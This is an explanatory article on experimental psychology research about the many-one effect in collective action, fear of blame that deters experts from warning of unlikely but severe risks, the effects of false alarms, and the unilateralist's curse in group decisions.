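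The paper has changed considerably since 2024. In March 2025 Lewis listed it as *The Collective-Action Bias*, with an invitation to revise it for the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. A newer version, *Does One Person Make a Difference?*, is a preprint. It calls the finding the "many-one effect" and extends the evidence from nine experiments to 13, with a total of 8,402 participants. Its explanation is that people are more sensitive to scale when considering benefits to society than personal costs, because they can compare the benefits with the size of the problem. If 10,000 people's inconvenience feels only 1,000 times as bad as one person's, while the benefit feels 10,000 times as large, someone could think the benefit is three times as large as the inconvenience for the whole group but only 0.3 times as large for one walker.

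Other research supports the idea that people judge help by the share of a problem it solves. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a paper on why people decline to help, describes an experiment in which participants thought better of a programme that saved two lives when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*, Adrian Camilleri and Richard Larrick found that messages adding up the benefits of many people's actions can motivate people to help.

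The many-one effect appeared in adults and children, and in both individualist and collectivist populations, so a Western habit of thinking about individuals is unlikely to be the cause. It also influenced how elected policymakers judged policy and how lawyers and judges interpreted a lawsuit over climate policy. Legal training apparently does not remove it, which could matter if a court has to decide whether one party's emissions are large enough to count.

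In some experiments different people judged the single actor and the group, and in others the same people judged both. The second design is the harder test, since participants can see that they are giving two different verdicts on the same trade-off. Participants also decided how other people should spend real bonus payments. Their own money wasn't at stake, so selfishness can't explain their choices.

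Sometimes, though, one person's contribution does achieve little. Santos, Levin and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Biased perceptions explain collective action deadlocks*, model problems in which the main benefit arrives only when enough members of a group contribute. Below that threshold, a lone contributor makes a sacrifice for little result, and people who underestimate how many others will help may give up on a goal within reach. Their mistake is about what other people will do, not about the effect of their own act. Even with a threshold, a single act can have value. If the $30,000 of clean air in the illustration arrived all at once, at some unknown number of walkers between 1 and 10,000, each walker would have a one in 10,000 chance of being decisive, and the expected benefit would still be $3.

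The many-one team tested the threshold explanation by describing problems in which each additional person achieves less than the one before. One person acting alone then does more good per person than many people acting together, so someone reasoning about impact should find the lone action more worthwhile. Participants still judged action by many people worthwhile more often. If they believed the description, this is strong evidence against thresholds as a full explanation.

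People told that one commuter's walk improves the air by a stated amount may still treat that amount as zero. If they do so because they can't imagine such a small effect mattering, they show the bias the 2024 version describes, but if they distrust the researchers' figures, their answer may be sensible. The newer version puts less emphasis on false beliefs and more on how people weigh drawbacks against benefits, which makes the finding easier to defend but leaves it less clear that people are making an error.

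Fairness is harder to rule out as an explanation. Asking one person to walk while 9,999 others drive may seem unfair even if the walk does more good than harm, and people may say "not worth it" to express that. The unfairness remains with diminishing returns and with real money, since people may dislike making one stranger pay for a benefit that everyone shares. But fairness alone doesn't explain why one person's help would seem less worthwhile when the problem is larger, while the explanation based on the size of the problem does. Both explanations could be partly right.

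According to the 2024 abstract, even the most altruistic people may worsen collective problems through misjudgment. This goes further than the experiments, which mainly measured what people thought others should do. Someone who considers a single walk pointless may still walk out of duty or habit. The newer abstract omits the claim and covers only how people assess the actions of others.

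## Experiments on fear of blame, in warning others and in acting alone

A single expert can warn society about a danger and move many other people to act. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on which Lewis is the last of four authors, reports ten studies with 5,342 participants on why experts might keep quiet. It argues that fear of blame discourages warnings most when the danger is severe but unlikely.

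Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance of disaster and persuades a government to prepare for it. The disaster probably won't happen, and the preparations will then look like a waste. Because of outcome bias, people will blame the expert even if preparing was the right decision. An expert who foresees this has a reason to say nothing. Silence is safer because, even if the disaster happens, nobody may know that the expert saw it coming.

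### Warnings that will probably turn out wrong

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of a new virus emerging within three years. Without a vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people. The experts could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never emerged. Even if "millions" meant only two million, the expected toll would be 0.05 × 2,000,000 = 100,000 deaths, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 for each expected death it prevented, which is less than governments routinely pay to prevent a death.

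Half of the participants read that their warning would carry their name, and the other half read that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Average willingness to warn was above the midpoint of 4 both anonymously and in public, so the average participant leaned towards warning even in public. The study shows that publicity makes people less willing to warn, but it does not show that most would stay silent. Some participants may also have preferred anonymity for reasons other than blame, since a named expert might expect harassment or months of interviews.

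A second study tested whether the low probability itself matters. Its 539 American participants imagined that they were about to warn of an extremely damaging storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are almost the same:

0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000

0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Participants then said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of their monthly income to issue the warning anonymously. They were more willing when the storm was unlikely. Two later studies made similar comparisons among elected local policymakers in the US and among AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

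| Participants | Measure | Unlikely but severe risk | Likely but smaller risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 US adults | Willingness to pay for anonymity | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| 539 US adults | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 498 local policymakers | Preference for signing the warning (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 4.14 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

The policymakers imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They would alert the public in a newspaper article, which they could sign or publish anonymously. Caviola and colleagues report that policymakers favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely, which fits the averages only if higher numbers mean a preference for signing. Policymakers therefore leaned towards signing in both cases, but by about a quarter of a point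 less when the loss was unlikely.

The AI researchers imagined warning the government and the public over the next five years about risks from advanced AI, such as job losses, AI suffering and catastrophic events. They worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but major risk than of a more likely but smaller one, although the study presented both as equally important to prepare for. The study measured worry about criticism, which may not stop someone from speaking up.

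All these comparisons changed probability and severity together. This kept the expected harm nearly equal, so the case for warning was about as strong in each version, but it also means that severity could explain part of the result. Someone who predicts 100 million deaths may expect ridicule however likely they say the deaths are. Hope of credit could also matter, because at 99% a named warner will almost certainly turn out to be right and has less reason to pay for anonymity. But fear of blame was higher at 1%, which suggests that credit isn't the whole explanation.

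The team also ran the storm study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants. These participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely, and were particularly concerned about blame. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people in a more collectivist country may care more about what others think of them. Another possible explanation is fear of the authorities. In January 2020, Chinese police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and participants who remembered this might have wanted anonymity to avoid punishment more than to avoid looking foolish.

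### Earlier warnings, evidence and hindsight

People were much more willing to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk when others had already done so, presumably because they would share the blame if nothing happened. This makes the first warning the hardest to give and potentially the most useful. The team showed in a simulation that differences of opinion among experts can start a cascade, in which those most convinced of a risk warn first and make it safer for others to follow.

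For example, suppose one of ten experts will speak regardless, another will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking, but without the first, none would. If the other nine were already worried, the cascade reveals concern they had been afraid to voice. But the public may take ten signatures as ten independent assessments even when some signatories have only followed the others.

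Participants were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence for the risk, as with an asteroid that anyone can see approaching. If the asteroid misses, nobody can say that the expert imagined it. An expert whose estimate rests on a model or a long chain of argument lacks that protection, and many of the least familiar risks are estimated in these ways.

The fear of blame seems justified. In another study, people judged a decision to warn as less justifiable when the risk did not materialise than when it did. Judges and lawyers also showed this outcome bias, although their work often requires them to assess what someone could reasonably have known. The bias could be stronger outside the experiments. In the virus scenario, the virus would still emerge after a successful vaccine programme, so everyone would see that the expert had been right, whereas a successful warning looks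 the same as a false alarm when precautions prevent the dangerous event itself.

### Whether false alarms should cost something

Reputational costs can also be useful. An expert who calls for a $10 billion vaccine doesn't pay for it, and may enjoy the attention that an alarming claim brings. If experts risked nothing by giving warnings, they would probably give too many. The risk of embarrassment gives them a reason to check their evidence first.

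False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Nautilus reports that a dam alarm in Carnation, Washington, repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, until he found that "nobody's coming up". One resident told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

In an online experiment, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel found that people who had experienced a forecast system prone to false alarms invested less in protection when it issued a warning. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* describes a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Sawada (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, concluded from a model of flood prediction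 that forecasters should consider public trust when deciding how likely a flood must be before they issue a warning.

These findings concern systems that repeatedly warn the same people. An expert who warns once about a possible pandemic is in a different position, although the public may group many experts together and lose patience with all of them.

It can be reasonable to penalize false alarms, but the penalty can still be too harsh. If a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds 1%. At a probability of 2%, 98 out of 100 justified warnings would be false alarms. Caviola and colleagues accept that society can't take every warning equally seriously. They recommend judging warners by their expertise, evidence and honesty, including whether they admit that a risk is speculative. A person who gives a 2% chance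 of disaster may deserve more trust than one who is certain of it, since doomsday cults seldom give low probabilities for their predictions.

How much trust a warner should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener suspects that an expert's "5%" risks actually happen only 0.1% of the time. If one of those risks doesn't happen, the odds that the expert exaggerates should rise by a factor of 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05, so one false alarm should hardly affect the expert's reputation. After 20 unrelated warnings with no disaster, the factor is 2.7, and after 50 it is about 12. If the expert had instead given a 90% chance for an event that had a 0.1% chance, a single non-event would multiply the odds by about 10. Under a fair system, overconfident experts would lose trust quickly, while those who warn about unlikely risks would be judged only over a long record. Kat Woods, in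 *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, similarly advises people to ask what probability the warner gave and whether it was high enough to justify precautions.

### Making it easier to warn

An anonymous channel for experts to report large risks is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. Caviola and colleagues suggest publishing each expert's estimate, evidence, qualifications and perhaps type of employer, but not their name. The first study shows that people would be more willing to use such a channel if it worked, but not that it would work, because the scenario assured participants that decision-makers would take their warning seriously whether or not it was anonymous. Real officials may discount a warning from someone they can't question. In a small field, an expert's qualifications and employer could also be enough to identify them, while a vaguer description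 would make the warning harder to trust.

Anonymity may also weaken the cascade. The team cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as someone whose public warnings made it easier for others to speak about its risks. An unnamed researcher would not have had the same effect.

Another proposal is for institutions to ask experts regularly to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones. Experts who answer a routine question are less likely to be accused of seeking attention. None of the ten studies tested this proposal, but it fits the evidence that people fear being the only person responsible for an alarm. Regular reviews would also record many estimates from each expert, which are needed to judge that expert's reliability fairly. One drawback is that the lists could become too long for anyone to read.

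Experts can also protect themselves by stating how likely they think the risk is. In the last of the ten studies, when a risk never materialised, people considered the person who had warned of it more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included a probability. The University of Washington experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn likewise found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that gave a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

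But a low probability can make a warning less credible. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, asked 389 policymakers to rate statements from an imagined United Nations climate report. One gave a 5% chance that temperatures would rise by 6.3°F or more, and another a 95% chance that they would rise by 3.8°F or more. Both statements can come from the same forecast, but policymakers found the 5% statement less credible. The result did not depend on always pairing low probabilities with extreme warming, because the researchers also used versions with "or less" in place of "or more". The difference was modest, at about 0.28 standard deviations, and it was similar among 308 judges and lawyers. Among 201 doctors who read about a treatment's possible effects, it was about twice as large.

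Neto and colleagues suggest that because credibility is hard to judge, people instead ask whether the event is likely, and find the forecast less credible if they think it isn't. If so, an expert who says "5%" may be less persuasive before the event and be blamed less after it. The weather experiment doesn't contradict this, since it compared warnings with and without a probability, while Neto and colleagues compared low probabilities with high ones. Their later paper, *Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly*, appears to build on these studies.

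Experts may also sound more credible if they word the same estimate differently. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich and colleagues (2025) found in eight experiments with 4,150 participants that calling an outcome "unlikely" suggested less agreement among scientists than saying it had "a small probability".

### Decisions that one person can impose

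Fear of blame can also stop people from doing harm. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) study decisions that any one member of a group can impose on everyone. Their main example is the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, and published its genome. Other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon, but they could not prevent publication once one team went ahead.

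The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several well-meaning people can make an event happen, it happens too often, because the most optimistic one decides. Suppose publishing a result would do more harm than good, and each of five people has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five hold back, and so a 41% chance that someone publishes. With ten people, that rises to 65%. If they all rely on the same flawed report, they will tend to make the mistake together, and the chance will stay closer to 10%.

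Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, plus three supplementary studies. Policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played economic games. Baldava sets out the rules of one of these games in *Unilateralist*, a computer model of it. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens B if any member chooses B, and otherwise opens A. Each member privately receives a clue that points to one box, and learns how likely the clue is to be right, from 51% to 100%.

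Someone playing alone should simply follow the clue. In a group, one member's choice of B changes the result only if nobody else chooses B, and the others' reluctance is itself evidence that the prize is in A. Each player should therefore require a stronger clue. Suppose two players both choose B only when a clue for B is at least t likely to be right, and that clue strengths are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The other player will then decline with probability t² if the prize is in B, and with probability 1 − (1 − t)² if it is in A. At the best threshold, a player whose clue is exactly t likely to be right gains nothing by choosing either way:

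t × t² = (1 − t) × [1 − (1 − t)²]

The solution is t = 2/3, so each player should choose B only if the clue is at least 67% likely to be right. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 74% for three players, 82% for five and 98% for a hundred.

People adjust far less than this. Baldava estimates from the experiment's data that players' average threshold is about 76% in a group of three and rises by only 0.025 percentage points for each extra member. At that rate, the threshold in a group of a hundred would be about 78%. If everyone used it, at least one player would wrongly choose B in 99% of the rounds in which the prize was in A. The group would win only about half the time, while one person following a single clue would win about three-quarters of the time.

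Lewis and colleagues explain their results by two opposing tendencies. People often impose an event when their own information suggests it is only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also avoid sole responsibility for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes decline to impose an event that looks desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. The second reduces this problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

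The approximated thresholds fit this account. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar makes players more cautious by 4.4 percentage points, although the best threshold doesn't depend on the size of the prize. In a group of three, the average threshold becomes about 80%, above the best value of 74%. However, a dollar is a small stake, and a game with exact probabilities leaves out much of what makes the horsepox decision difficult, including disagreement about what counts as a good outcome.

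Baldava notes that Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can act alone, which would reduce the curse without relying on anyone's fear of blame. The group could also vote or let one member decide. A vote uses everyone's information, while a single decision-maker discards most of it but keeps the chance of a mistake from growing with the number of people.

The curse can affect warnings too, since the most alarmed expert is likely to speak first. A warning is usually less dangerous than publishing a genome, because others can examine it before they act. But if officials respond to any single alarm, an anonymous channel could remove a useful restraint as well as a harmful one. Collecting estimates from several experts before publishing a warning would protect their names without letting the most alarmed expert decide alone.
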